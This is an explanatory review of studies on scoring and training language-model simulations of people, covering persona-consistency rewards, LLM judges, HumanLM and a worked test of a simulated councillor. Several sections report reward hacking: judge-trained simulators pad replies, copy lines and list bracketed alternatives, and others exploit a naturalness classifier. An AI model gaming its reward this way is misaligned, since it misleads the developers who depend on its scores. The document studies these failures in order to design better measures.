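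An LLM judge can avoid much of the problem if it compares the simulation with a held-out response and penalises every departure from it, including exaggeration. Gulaya divided 14 historical autobiographies in half, gave models a summary of each author's patterns of reasoning based on one half, and had them predict the author's responses to situations in the other. Five LLM judges then compared the predictions with what the author had written. Summaries of the wrong author helped the models much less, which is evidence that the score depends on information about the right person and not just on a detailed persona. The influencer study shows that giving the judge the real reply isn't enough if its instructions treat a missing catchphrase as a flaw but don't mention excessive use of one.

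Persona consistency is still a reasonable goal for fictional characters. A simulation can't exaggerate how often an invented Australian lawyer says "G'day", because there is no real rate to compare it with, and a game's designer may want players to recognise the character at once. PersonaGym's scores make sense for that purpose, but they can't show whether a simulation of a real lawyer would argue a case as that lawyer would.

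## What happens when a simulator is trained to raise its score?

A flawed score does more harm when researchers use it as a training reward than when they use it only to compare finished simulations. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, each reply is scored, and the model is adjusted slightly to make high-scoring replies more likely. After many rounds, the model tends to do whatever raises the score, including things its developers never meant to encourage. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the model gets no better at the task.

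### Training for consistency

Abdulhai and colleagues wanted simulated people to stay in character for a whole conversation. Their models played three roles: someone chatting with a stranger online, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient talking to a therapist. A second model played the other speaker. All the personas were invented, including a patient named Alex, a 34-year-old IT technician with imposter syndrome who puts every success down to luck.

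They defined three scores, with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge:

prompt-to-line consistency = lines that fit the persona / all lines

line-to-line consistency = later lines that contradict no earlier line / all later lines

question-and-answer consistency = answers that match the persona / all answers

For the prompt-to-line score, the judge sees only the persona and a single line. If just one of a simulated Ruth Hallam's ten lines contradicts her persona, by saying she has just joined the council, she scores 0.9. For the line-to-line score, the judge sees the conversation but not the persona. For the last score, the judge writes five multiple-choice questions about the persona, and the simulation answers them at successive points in the conversation.

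Thirty people checked the judge by rating lines for consistency from 1 to 6, and the researchers converted each rating into a yes or no. The paper's table shows that the judge agreed with people 80 per cent of the time on average, and people agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time, but its text gives these averages as 77 and 69 per cent. Agreement on the prompt-to-line score was 75 to 90 per cent, depending on the role, but it was 50 per cent on the question-and-answer score for online chat.

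Abdulhai and colleagues chose the prompt-to-line score as the reward. The line-to-line score had a weakness in long conversations. It rose as some simulations drifted away from their personas, probably because the out-of-character lines agreed with one another.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for each role. They fine-tuned it on conversations written by language models, then used reinforcement learning to raise the score of each line. The table shows the average prompt-to-line scores.

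| Role | Before training | Fine-tuning only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 |

The paper says that the method reduces inconsistency by over 55 per cent, which seems to refer to the 58.5 per cent rise in the chat partner's score. If inconsistency means the share of lines that the judge faulted, it fell by 95 per cent for the chat partner, 97 per cent for the student and 72 per cent for the patient. Fine-tuning alone, though, produced almost all of the chat partner's improvement.

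### What the consistency reward overlooks

The judge scores each line on its own, without the question, so it can't penalise repetition or tell whether a line answers what was asked. A simulated Hallam who replied to everything with her slogan could get a perfect score.

A published conversation from before the training shows how this works. Anaís is a social work student in Chicago who volunteers with undocumented immigrants, reads Pablo Neruda, does yoga, likes street art and enjoys cooking traditional dishes. All five of her lines are about food and how it connects people, and she scores 1.0. Food is a natural subject because she is talking to a chef, but few students would make the same point five times in a row.

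The judge could also be too literal. It faulted three of Alex's five lines, including one about feeling "on borrowed time", because Alex is supposed to credit luck, not fear disaster. Yet fear of being found out is typical of imposter syndrome. The judge accepted a line about having just been lucky, which is close to the persona's wording. Another patient, Henry, is a construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes. He brushes off the therapist four times, then admits that he is afraid of being exposed. The judge faulted only the admission, although much of a therapist's job is getting patients to open up.

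These verdicts come from untrained models, so they show what the reward favours, not what training produced. But a model trained on this reward would tend to have Alex mention luck in every line and Henry never open up. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats identity as static and may penalise justified changes of tone or view.

Some of the judge's verdicts were mistakes. It was supposed to answer yes if a line contradicted the student's background. For one student who likes to connect ideas across subjects, it wrote that all five lines suited the persona but answered yes to three of them, so the student scored 0.4. Part of the improvement in students' scores may therefore come from wording that is less likely to cause these mistakes.

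Abdulhai and colleagues did not measure exaggeration or compare variety before and after training, and because their personas were invented, they had no real people to compare the simulations with. They did notice that the untrained Llama model's conversations were much more diverse than a Mistral model's, and they give this as the reason for Llama's lower scores. In online chat, Llama scored 0.619 and Mistral 0.955.

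After the simulator was trained, GPT-4o-mini graded ten conversations per role on other qualities. The simulated patients got 40 per cent for adaptivity, 35 per cent for informativeness and 50 per cent for variety of strategy. There are no grades for the untrained model, so these low scores may not be a result of the training.

### The case for consistency training

Untrained simulations make errors that real people would not. According to his persona, Ethan grew up in Wisconsin and works for a brewery, but in conversation he claims to come from the Pacific Northwest and to work in search and rescue. Deborah, who lives in West Virginia, repeats word for word the other speaker's sentence praising the parks of Duluth, Minnesota, as if it were about her own life. The judge rightly marked her down, but for naming the wrong city, not for copying.

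These errors become more common as some conversations go on. Without reinforcement learning, the simulated patients averaged 0.74 in ten-line conversations and 0.57 in sixty-line ones. With it, they averaged 0.95 and 0.88. A bigger model doesn't necessarily help. Without this training, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.64 as a patient and Qwen3-32B scored 0.46.

Consistency matters even more when developers use simulated people to train another system. Abdulhai and colleagues cite earlier work on AI tutors in which the tutor could easily persuade a simulated student to switch to a learning style that was easier to teach, so it could earn its reward without teaching better. A simulated patient who recovers after a single kind sentence would mislead an AI therapist in the same way.

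The benefits are clearest for facts. Ethan comes from Wisconsin in every conversation, so rewarding the model for never contradicting this can only make the simulation more accurate. But rewarding the same consistency in his moods, habits and opinions may exaggerate them.

### When the judge can see the real reply

A judge could instead compare each simulated reply with what a person really said. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) tested whether this works as a reward in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. They trained a small Qwen model to predict what a speaker says next in DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations written by people.

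Gandhi and colleagues trained some versions of the model using scores from an LLM judge. For each conversation, the model wrote 16 replies, and the judge compared each with the real one, giving up to one point for having the same meaning and up to one for including all the same information. The researchers trained other versions directly on the real replies, making those replies more probable. They tried both methods with and without letting the model write out its reasoning before it replied.

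The judge's scores rose steadily, reaching about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. To test whether the models had become better at predicting people, Gandhi and colleagues measured the average log-probability the models gave to real replies left out of training, where closer to zero is better. Two annotators also compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which were real, and chose the more appropriate reply in each pair. A model whose replies were as appropriate as the real ones would win about half the time.

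| Training | Average log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5 |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0 |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0 |
| Real replies | −1.72 | 47.25 |
| Real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75 |

The log-probabilities appear to be averages per token (a word or piece of a word). If so, the untrained model typically gave the real next token a probability of about 3 per cent. Training on the real replies raised this to 18 per cent, or 29 per cent with reasoning. Training on the judge's score lowered it to about 1 per cent, or less than 0.01 per cent with reasoning.

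Log-probability alone would be a slightly unfair test because two of the models had trained on exactly that measure. Reinforcement learning also often makes a model concentrate on a few replies, which lowers the probability of all others even if those few are good. The annotators' choices are more independent evidence. With only 100 replies per model, the difference between 47.25 and 49.75 per cent means little, but two models that never won a comparison had clearly become worse.

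The judge-trained models learned to write very long replies, repeat details of the conversation back to the other speaker and ask needless questions. They sometimes copied recent lines word for word, or put several alternative replies in brackets so that one might match the real reply. This worked because a reply that includes more is more likely to cover what is in the real one. When Gandhi and colleagues filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, the models learned others.

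A stronger judge might have prevented some of this. The judge was the same small model that was being trained, and the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use throughout. But even Opus judged some qualities poorly. On 50 examples, its ratings of whether a reply matched the real one correlated with people's ratings at only 0.35 for style and 0.34 for the speaker's intention. Gandhi and colleagues therefore left both out of the reward, although they are central to simulating a particular person.

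Reasoning made the judge-trained model worse and the other one better. In the successful version, Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the model for thoughts that made the real reply more probable. Ideally they would have maximised the reply's overall probability across all the thoughts the model might have, but training on this directly is unstable. They used a quantity that can never exceed its logarithm:

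log P(reply) ≥ average of log P(reply, given the thought)

Suppose the model is equally likely to generate either of two thoughts, and the real reply has a probability of 0.4 after one and 0.1 after the other. The reply's overall probability is 0.25, and the natural logarithm of that is −1.39. The average of the two separate logarithms is −1.61. This average can never exceed the logarithm of the overall probability, so raising it also raises the minimum that the overall figure can take. Long or flattering thoughts don't raise the score unless they help to predict what the person said.

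Gandhi and colleagues' experiment shows that training can raise a score while making a simulation less like people. It doesn't show that training produces caricature, because the conversations didn't simulate specific people and the bad replies were wordy and overpolite, which is closer to an exaggerated chatbot than to an exaggerated person. Abdulhai and colleagues trained for consistency with a persona, but couldn't test whether the results were closer to any real person. Neither study trained a simulation of a named person and measured caricature before and after. The claim that such training would exaggerate someone like Hallam is an inference from what the training rewards and from the earlier calculation of why exaggeration raises the score.

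### Rewriting the persona to raise a score

Developers can also search for the highest-scoring persona without changing the model. *Profile-LLM* (Dai, Shie and colleagues, 2025) did this for five personality traits. One language model wrote profiles that included a career, values, hobbies and habits. At each step, it received the best profiles so far with their scores and wrote eight more.

The score came from a multiple-choice test. Each question describes a situation and offers four responses, two typical of people high in the trait and two typical of people low in it. The score was the share of questions on which the simulation chose a high-trait response to both the original wording and a paraphrase. The aim was to get as close to 1 as possible, so the ideal simulation would show the trait in every situation.

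For neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.163 without a profile, 0.434 with a plain description of the trait and 0.870 with the best profile. The larger Gemma-3-27B scored 0.986 with the same profile.

The profiles became more dramatic as the scores rose. According to summaries by GPT-4o, an early profile for neuroticism was about mediating between feuding artists, a later one was about negotiating with a hostage-taker, and one of the last was about a dangerous rescue in a high-rise building. Dai and colleagues sampled one profile from each stage at random, so this progression could partly be luck. One profile also turned an extravert's best-known traits into a job, making the character a "Joyful Ambassador" whose hobbies include "Joy-Boosting Events".

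Dai and colleagues suggest stopping the search early to get a milder personality, which should work for the traits whose scores rose gradually. But a developer simulating a real person would need to know that person's score to decide when to stop.

Larger models can overshoot without any search. When Dai and colleagues told Gemma-3-27B that it was an assistant with "a bit" of neuroticism, its neuroticism score rose from 0.324 to 0.860. Asking for a very neurotic assistant raised it only to 0.973. For extraversion, "a bit" raised the score from 0.183 to 0.719. There are no human scores for comparison, but asking for a little of either trait put the score most of the way up the scale.

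### Role-play models

This kind of reward is most common in role-play, because companies train models to play characters in games and companion apps. Direct counts of overacting or repeated catchphrases before and after such training are hard to find, but several papers from 2026 report on variety and repetition.

The closest evidence comes from *HER* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on dialogues drawn from fiction and then applied reinforcement learning. A judge model compared each new reply with one from the fine-tuned version and gave 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. *HER* warns that a model can easily game role-play rewards with long replies or emotional words, and the team balanced the judge's training examples to reduce its preference for long replies. The resulting model, also called HER, scored 30 per cent higher than Qwen3-32B on a role-play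 benchmark.

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave HER and other models a personality questionnaire to answer as 1,144 invented people. Each persona had 26 attributes, including a low, neutral or high level of each of the five main personality traits. They compared the models' answers with those of the real participants in *Twin-2K-500*.

One measure, coverage, is the share of real people who have at least one simulated person with similar answers. Another, Cohen's *d*, measures the gap between personas with high and low levels of a trait as the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread within a group.

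| Model | Coverage | Gap between high and low (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 13.7 |
| With role-play fine-tuning | 0.56 | 9.6 |
| HER, with reinforcement learning as well | 0.38 | 11.0 |

HER was therefore better than the original model at playing fictional characters, but its simulated population resembled fewer real people. Reinforcement learning also appears to have widened the gap between high and low personas, though the gap stayed smaller than it was before any role-play training. Xiao and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model in the middle row to approximate HER's first stage, so other differences between that model and HER could account for some of the change.

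They also found that every model that followed its trait levels closely had a *d* above 6, and they note that personality researchers consider 2 huge. This comparison makes the exaggeration look more certain than it is, because the usual standards are for groups such as men and women, whereas these groups are defined by their level of the trait. If people's scores followed a bell curve, comparing the top and bottom thirds would give a *d* of about 4, and the top and bottom tenths about 8.5. A *d* of 11 or 13.7 is still very large, but 6 or 7 could be realistic if "high" means unusually high.

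Role-play training can also make simulations blander. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on literary characters reduced *d* from 7.8 to 4.1 and coverage from 0.47 to 0.16. The fine-tuned model chose the midpoint of the scale for 84 per cent of its answers.

Other developers report repetition. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained a small model to write stories using an LLM judge's scores on a list of criteria. The model's score for repeated phrases, where lower is better, rose from 11.5 to 13.6. Comparing stories in pairs and training in stages instead brought it down to 7.5. These were ordinary stories, not simulations of people. MiniMax, which runs the role-play app Talkie, trains on signs of what users like, such as how long they keep talking. In *A Deep Dive into the MiniMax-M2-her* (2026), the company names loss of variety as the main risk of this training and says it stops training early when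 variety drops.

Reinforcement learning can also be used against repetition, because its effect depends on which behaviour the reward favours. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that sometimes copied earlier dialogue word for word and wrote longer replies as a conversation went on. Its developers then used reinforcement learning to try to correct both faults.

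Many role-play researchers want more recognisable characters. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the example of Selene Orrick, an invented expedition leader. Before training, the model's reply would have suited any cautious leader. Afterwards, it included more details from her profile, such as her amber eyes and her scar. The paper presents this as an improvement, which is reasonable for a fictional character.

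People may prefer replies that real people would not give. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) sorts advice into five styles, one of which is mainly reassuring. The reassuring style made up 27 per cent of replies from a base version of Olmo 3 and 74 per cent after its chatbot training. Training the chatbot on real people's advice restored the variety, which rose from 2.3 to between 4.1 and 4.4 on a scale from 1 (a single style) to 5 (equal use of all five). People scored 4.1. The model also became better at matching the style of the person who had answered each question. But human judges rejected the results, because the advice was often cynical or encouraged bad behaviour. Rewarding the replies that judges liked would therefore have made the model's advice less like real people's.

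## What could be scored instead of consistency?

Researchers can also score a simulation against what the person really said, but they then have to decide which parts of the real reply matter. If the simulated Ruth Hallam says "Fine, shut it on Mondays" and the real one said "Yes, close it", the replies share only one word but give the same answer.

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *HUMANLM* that a model fine-tuned to reproduce people's replies learns mostly surface habits. Someone might disagree sarcastically one day ("well, what a promising start") and bluntly, with emojis, the next. The model learns to use emojis and words like "bad" because they come up often, but it may not learn when the person is sarcastic or what they object to. In the paper's illustration, the fine-tuned model tries to reproduce a person's comment on wildfire news and gets the emojis but misses the main points.

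### Scoring what a reply means

Wu and colleagues trained their alternative, HumanLM, on six "state dimensions" that lie behind a reply:

- **Belief:** how the person thinks people or the world work, such as "people don't change unless they're forced to".
- **Goal:** what the person is trying to do, such as persuade someone or make fun of them.
- **Value:** what the person thinks should matter.
- **Stance:** whether the person agrees with a particular claim or proposal.
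- **Emotion:** what the person feels, how strongly, and about what.
- **Communication:** how the person builds the reply, for example by telling a story or by stating a conclusion with little explanation.

Hallam's stance in her answer about the library is that it should close on Mondays, and one of her values is that people on farms should have a library service too. She could express both without her slogan.

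HumanLM starts from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. During training, the model receives a person's profile and something that person replied to, then makes four attempts at either the reply or a description of one of the six states. An LLM judge compares the attempts with the real reply, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely. Wu and colleagues score the states separately because a single score for the whole reply doesn't show which parts were right. A reply with the wrong stance could get the same score as one with the wrong emotion.

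The judge picks out one to three key points in the real reply and rates from 0 to 1 how well the attempt matches each. The average of these ratings is the coverage. The judge then subtracts a penalty, also from 0 to 1, for anything irrelevant or unsupported that the attempt adds:

score = coverage − penalty, with a minimum of 0

Suppose the key points of Hallam's answer are that the library should close on Mondays, that the farms depend on the van, and that she would look at it again in a year. A simulated answer that makes the first two points has a coverage of 0.67. If it also complains about parking charges, a penalty of 0.3 would lower its score to 0.37. This scoring gives the model a reason to leave out a favourite topic that the person didn't mention, whereas the judge in the influencer study was told to mark down missing catchphrases.

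### The 26,000-person benchmark

To test HumanLM, Wu and colleagues built Humanual, a benchmark of 216,000 replies by 26,000 people. It contains YouTube comments on news, Amazon book reviews, Reddit users' verdicts on personal disputes, responses to political blogs, messages to chatbots, and emails from the energy company Enron. A language model wrote each person's profile from up to 20 of their earliest replies, except for the chatbot users, who had none. All the test replies came later than the training replies. The table shows the average scores, multiplied by 100.

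| Training | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| Real replies | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Judge's score for the whole reply | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| HumanLM | – | 13.2 |

HumanLM scored higher than the best other method on each of the six datasets. Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 16.3 per cent, ranging from 4.3 per cent for chatbot messages to 36 per cent for book reviews. But HumanLM's score of 13.2 out of 100 is still low, so it usually misses most of what the person said or adds things they didn't say.

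Fine-tuning on real replies produced the right tone, but the model's replies were too long and often took the opposite side from the person it was simulating. On the Reddit disputes, the stance score was 38.8 without training, 22.7 after fine-tuning and 49.9 for HumanLM. On the chatbot messages and emails, though, fine-tuning slightly raised the stance score.

Gandhi and colleagues found the reverse in everyday dialogue, where training on real replies worked well and training on a judge's score failed. The findings conflict partly because their annotators chose the more natural and appropriate reply, and such a reply can still give an opinion the speaker doesn't hold.

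The judge's score has the same weakness as simple accuracy. It rewards agreement with each real reply, so it can favour a simulation that never departs from the person's usual opinion.

### Why did a judge's reward help here?

The most likely reason is that HumanLM's judge deducts for additions and excessive length. It also gives 0 to a reply that merely copies the conversation. Gandhi and colleagues describe no deduction for additions, so long replies could score well. HumanLM's judge, GPT-5-mini, was also much stronger than the model being trained, while Gandhi and colleagues used the same small model in both roles. HumanLM also had a profile of most of the people, whereas Gandhi and colleagues' model had no information about the speakers.

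However, LLM judges supplied both the reward and the main test. Wu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini in training and Claude Haiku 4.5 in testing, and a third judge, Gemini 3 Pro, also ranked HumanLM first on the political blogs. But the judges apparently followed the same instructions, so a trick that exploits those instructions could work on all three. Wu and colleagues also don't report the probability that HumanLM gives to real replies, and Gandhi and colleagues' judge-trained models did very badly on that measure. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) contrasts Humanual's reliance on a judge with Gandhi and colleagues' result, and notes that some researchers now prefer statistical measures of how human a simulation is.

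A study with 111 participants provides more independent evidence. Wu and colleagues built a profile of each participant from their answers to questions about their values and how they communicate. Each participant then wrote a reply to a Reddit post and rated how similar three simulated replies were to their own. HumanLM's reply was the most similar for 41.4 per cent of participants, compared with 30.6 per cent for the untrained model with reasoning and 27.9 per cent for the model trained on the judge's score for the whole reply. HumanLM's average rating was 6.5 out of 10. The paper gives both 55.9 and 68.6 per cent as the share of participants who found its reply mostly similar or nearly identical to their own.

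Training on whole-reply scores had raised the judge's score from 8.4 to 10.4, but participants found the trained model's replies no more like their own than the untrained model's, and the trained model sometimes repeated the same argument. The second and third places suggest that the judge's reward may have failed here too when researchers used it alone, so the six states may matter more than the judge's scores indicate. This reading is tentative because the difference is only 31 participants against 34.

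The participants' high ratings don't necessarily mean that HumanLM simulated them as individuals. In one of the posts, two women hide their stepsister's passport so that she will miss a family holiday and look after their children. Most people would probably take the stepsister's side, so a simulation of one person would resemble most other people's replies too. Wu and colleagues did not test whether another participant's profile would have worked as well. They also did not count emojis or favourite phrases before and after training, so their claim that HumanLM depends less on surface habits rests on examples and on its scores for content.

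### Making the judge harder to fool

A classifier can replace the judge, but a model can learn to exploit that too. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), simulated users learned to get the top naturalness score from a fixed classifier within 75 training steps, mainly by writing much longer messages and having shorter conversations. The proposed remedy is to retrain the classifier regularly on the simulator's latest output, so that a trick stops working soon after the simulator finds it.

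*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) caps the reward for seeming human. An LLM judge is given a person's history, a real reply and a simulated one, and rates which reply the person wrote on a scale from 1 (the real one) to 7 (the simulated one). Ratings above 5 earn nothing extra, because a simulated reply that looks much more human than the real one is probably exploiting the judge. The same reasoning applies to caricature, since a simulation that sounds more like Hallam than Hallam does shouldn't be rewarded for the difference. The cap is one point above the middle of the scale, so it leaves a small reward for beating the real reply.

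### Predicting the other half of an autobiography

Gulaya's *Beyond Recall* scores predictions of what people did, and includes the check that the HumanLM study lacks. It tests whether a short account of how someone reasons helps a model predict their behaviour. Gulaya develops Base Layer, the software that writes these accounts, and so has an interest in the result.

Base Layer takes half of each of 14 autobiographies and writes an account of about 5,000 words from it. Many entries in these accounts describe a pattern, when it applies and when it doesn't. For example, one entry is that Saint Augustine describes a past failure of his own in full before drawing any conclusion from it, with a warning that this pattern doesn't apply to other people's failures. Such warnings might keep a model from overusing a pattern, but Gulaya did not test the accounts without them.

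For each author, Claude Haiku 4.5 then answers 39 questions based on the other half of the book. Five LLM judges compare each answer with the original passage. An answer scores 1 if it is a refusal or irrelevant, 2 if the prediction is wrong, 3 if it gets the right area of behaviour but the wrong outcome, 4 if it gets the general direction right, and 5 if it gets the specific outcome right. The table shows the average scores for the nine authors the model knew least about.

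| Information given to the model | Approximate tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.55 |
| Account of the author's reasoning | 7,000 | 2.23 |
| List of facts | 10,000 | 2.35 |
| Facts and account | 17,000 | 2.44 |
| Full text of the half | 163,000 | 2.46 |

The account alone produced three quarters of the full text's improvement at about 4 per cent of its length. A plain list of facts did slightly better, and adding the account to the facts raised the score by only 0.09. With both, a third of the answers moved from 1 to 2, meaning that a wrong prediction replaced a refusal or an irrelevant answer. Even with the full text, the average answer scored between a wrong prediction and one that had the right area but the wrong outcome.

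The account fell furthest short of the full text for Georg Ebers, a German Egyptologist, scoring 1.54 against 2.18. The text contains stories about childhood fights and particular teachers, which the account reduces to general principles. For Olaudah Equiano and Zitkala-Ša, the model did better with no information than with both the facts and the account. The same was true of Benjamin Franklin, whom Gulaya added as an example of an author the model already knew well. With the account alone, Franklin's average fell from 3.77 to 3.37. A summary of a famous person's principles can therefore displace better knowledge the model already had.

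### Using somebody else's account

Gulaya also gave the model the wrong person's account, using 13 of the authors. The figures show how far each kind of account moved the average score from what the model achieved with no information:

| Account given to the model | Change in score |
|---|---|
| The author's own | +0.35 |
| A randomly chosen other author's | +0.15 |
| An author's from a distant culture and period | −0.25 |

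In this control, a random stranger's account produced 0.15, perhaps in part because any account makes the model more likely to guess instead of refusing. So the whole 0.35 can't be credited to what the author's own account contains about them.

Some questions hardly depend on the person. One was what the conquistador Bernal Díaz would expect his commander, Hernán Cortés, to do when offered help on a strenuous climb. Cortés refused the help. The model predicted the refusal from the account of Sunity Devee, an Indian memoirist born centuries later, and scored 4.60. It scored 4.80 with Díaz's own account and the facts about him. But with Devee's account, it wrongly attributed the refusal to spiritual discipline rather than leadership.

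The control also has a weakness, because in 61 per cent of the answers based on a wrong account, the model pointed out that the account didn't match the person in the question. For example, when given Díaz's account and a question about Mary Seacole, a Jamaican nurse in the Crimean War, it identified the account as a sixteenth-century conquistador's and declined to predict. A refusal normally scores 1, so the gap between right and wrong accounts partly measures how obvious the swap was. Swapping the accounts of two nurses from the same war would be a harder and fairer test.

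No human judges checked the scores, and both halves of an autobiography present the author as they wished to appear. Someone who exaggerates their own courage in one half will probably do so in the other. A simulation could then score well by reproducing the author's caricature of themselves.

### A test for one simulated person

These studies suggest a way to test a single simulation for both exaggeration and judgment. In this invented example, the council leader's office wants to know which proposals Hallam might support, and can use either Simulator A or Simulator B. Only Simulator A was trained to raise its persona-consistency score.

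The office collects 200 of Hallam's replies to reporters and 60 of her votes, all more recent than any data given to the simulators or their underlying models, so neither simulator can have memorized the answers. Both simulators then answer the same questions, which are specific because vague topics make caricature more likely.

| Check | Hallam | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that fit the persona, according to an LLM judge (%) | 70 | 98 | 74 |
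| Replies that mention parking charges (%) | 20 | 56 | 16 |
| Replies that quote statistics (%) | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Votes predicted correctly (%) | – | 75 | 75 |
| Average log score on all 60 votes | – | −0.79 | −0.49 |
| Average probability given to her real vote, 45 usual votes (%) | – | 95 | 80 |
| Average probability given to her real vote, 15 exceptions (%) | – | 5 | 40 |
| Average log score with another councillor's persona | – | −0.79 | −0.65 |

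Simulator A scores higher on persona consistency and does better on the 45 usual votes, but it does worse on parking charges, the overall log score and the exceptions. The two simulators are equally accurate on votes overall and equally far off on statistics.

**Signature features.** Perkins's definition of exaggeration gives a simple formula. If *s* is the simulation's rate for a feature, *t* is the target's and *n* is the average among comparable people, then:

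exaggeration = (*s* − *n*) / (*t* − *n*)

The formula has the same form as CoMPosT's, but *t* now comes from the real person. A simulation that scores 1 is accurate, one that scores higher is exaggerated, and one that scores between 0 and 1 is too bland. A negative score means the simulation is on the opposite side of the average from the real person. The average councillor mentions parking in 2 per cent of replies, so Simulator A scores (56 − 2) / (20 − 2), or 3, and Simulator B scores 0.78. Hallam quotes statistics less than the average councillor, who does so in 30 per cent of replies. Simulator A exaggerates this too, with a score of 1.4, while Simulator B scores 0.6.

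For this check, the office needs replies by other councillors on similar occasions. It should choose the features from Hallam's older replies, because features chosen from the test set may be common there only by chance. With 200 replies, a true rate of 20 per cent has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so Simulator B's 16 per cent may not be a real shortfall. Rarer features need more replies. The formula is also unreliable if Hallam is close to the average, because it then divides by a number close to zero. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the simulation mentions parking in the right replies.

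**Consistency.** The office asks the same judge to score Hallam's own replies. Only 70 per cent of them fit the persona, so that is the target for the simulators. Simulator A misses it by 28 points and Simulator B by 4. Repeating a few questions to measure her test-retest accuracy would show how much of her inconsistency is just chance. A simulation can match her score with a very different mixture of replies, so this check can detect a simulation that is too consistent but can't show that one is accurate.

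**Decisions.** To get probabilities, the office runs each simulator 18 times on every vote. It then adds one imaginary answer for each side, so an answer given all 18 times gets a probability of 95 per cent (19 out of 20) instead of 100. Simulator A opposes the council leader every time. Simulator B gives a 90 per cent chance of opposition on 40 votes and 45 per cent on the other 20. Hallam sided with the leader on 5 of the 40 and 10 of the 20.

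When the office turns these probabilities into yes or no predictions, both simulators are right 75 per cent of the time. Their log scores differ, and a score closer to zero is better. Someone who knew only that Hallam opposes the leader three times out of four, and gave a 75 per cent chance of opposition every time, would score −0.56. Simulator A scores worse than that and Simulator B scores better, although with only 60 votes B's better score could be luck.

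**Exceptions.** The office should decide which votes count as departures from type before it runs the simulators. A simple rule is to include any vote that someone who had read only Hallam's one-line persona would predict wrongly. For Hallam, these are the 15 votes on which she sided with the leader. On average, Simulator B gave her actual vote a 40 per cent chance in these cases, and Simulator A gave it 5 per cent. These votes can't be the whole test, because a simulator that always predicted she would side with the leader would get all of them right and every other vote wrong. Exceptions are also scarce. A councillor who departed from type in only 5 per cent of votes would need a record of 300 votes to provide 15 exceptions.

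Finally, the office replaces Hallam's persona with that of another councillor who opposes the leader about as often, and scores the results against Hallam's votes. Simulator A's score doesn't change, so it has been simulating a typical opposition councillor. Only 6 of the 20 votes that Simulator B now marks as likely exceptions are real ones, and its score falls by 0.16 to −0.65 because it no longer has information about Hallam. The office should try several other councillors, since any one of them might happen to vote like her. It should also remove names and other obvious clues so that the model can't detect the swap.

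Votes don't show Hallam's reasons, and a simulator can predict a vote correctly for the wrong reasons, as the model did with Cortés. HumanLM's comparison of key points can test the reasons in her replies, preferably with someone who knows her checking the judge's work. But the council has already dealt with every kind of question in this test. To find out how a simulator handles a new kind of problem, the office would have to ask Hallam about one and keep her answer from the simulator.

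Most voters and customers leave no such record. Researchers would have to ask them dozens of questions, repeat some of the questions weeks later, and ask comparable people the same questions. For a large group, they could question only a random sample this way and use the results to judge the method that produced all the simulations. They would then know how often the method exaggerates people, but not which of the untested simulations are caricatures.
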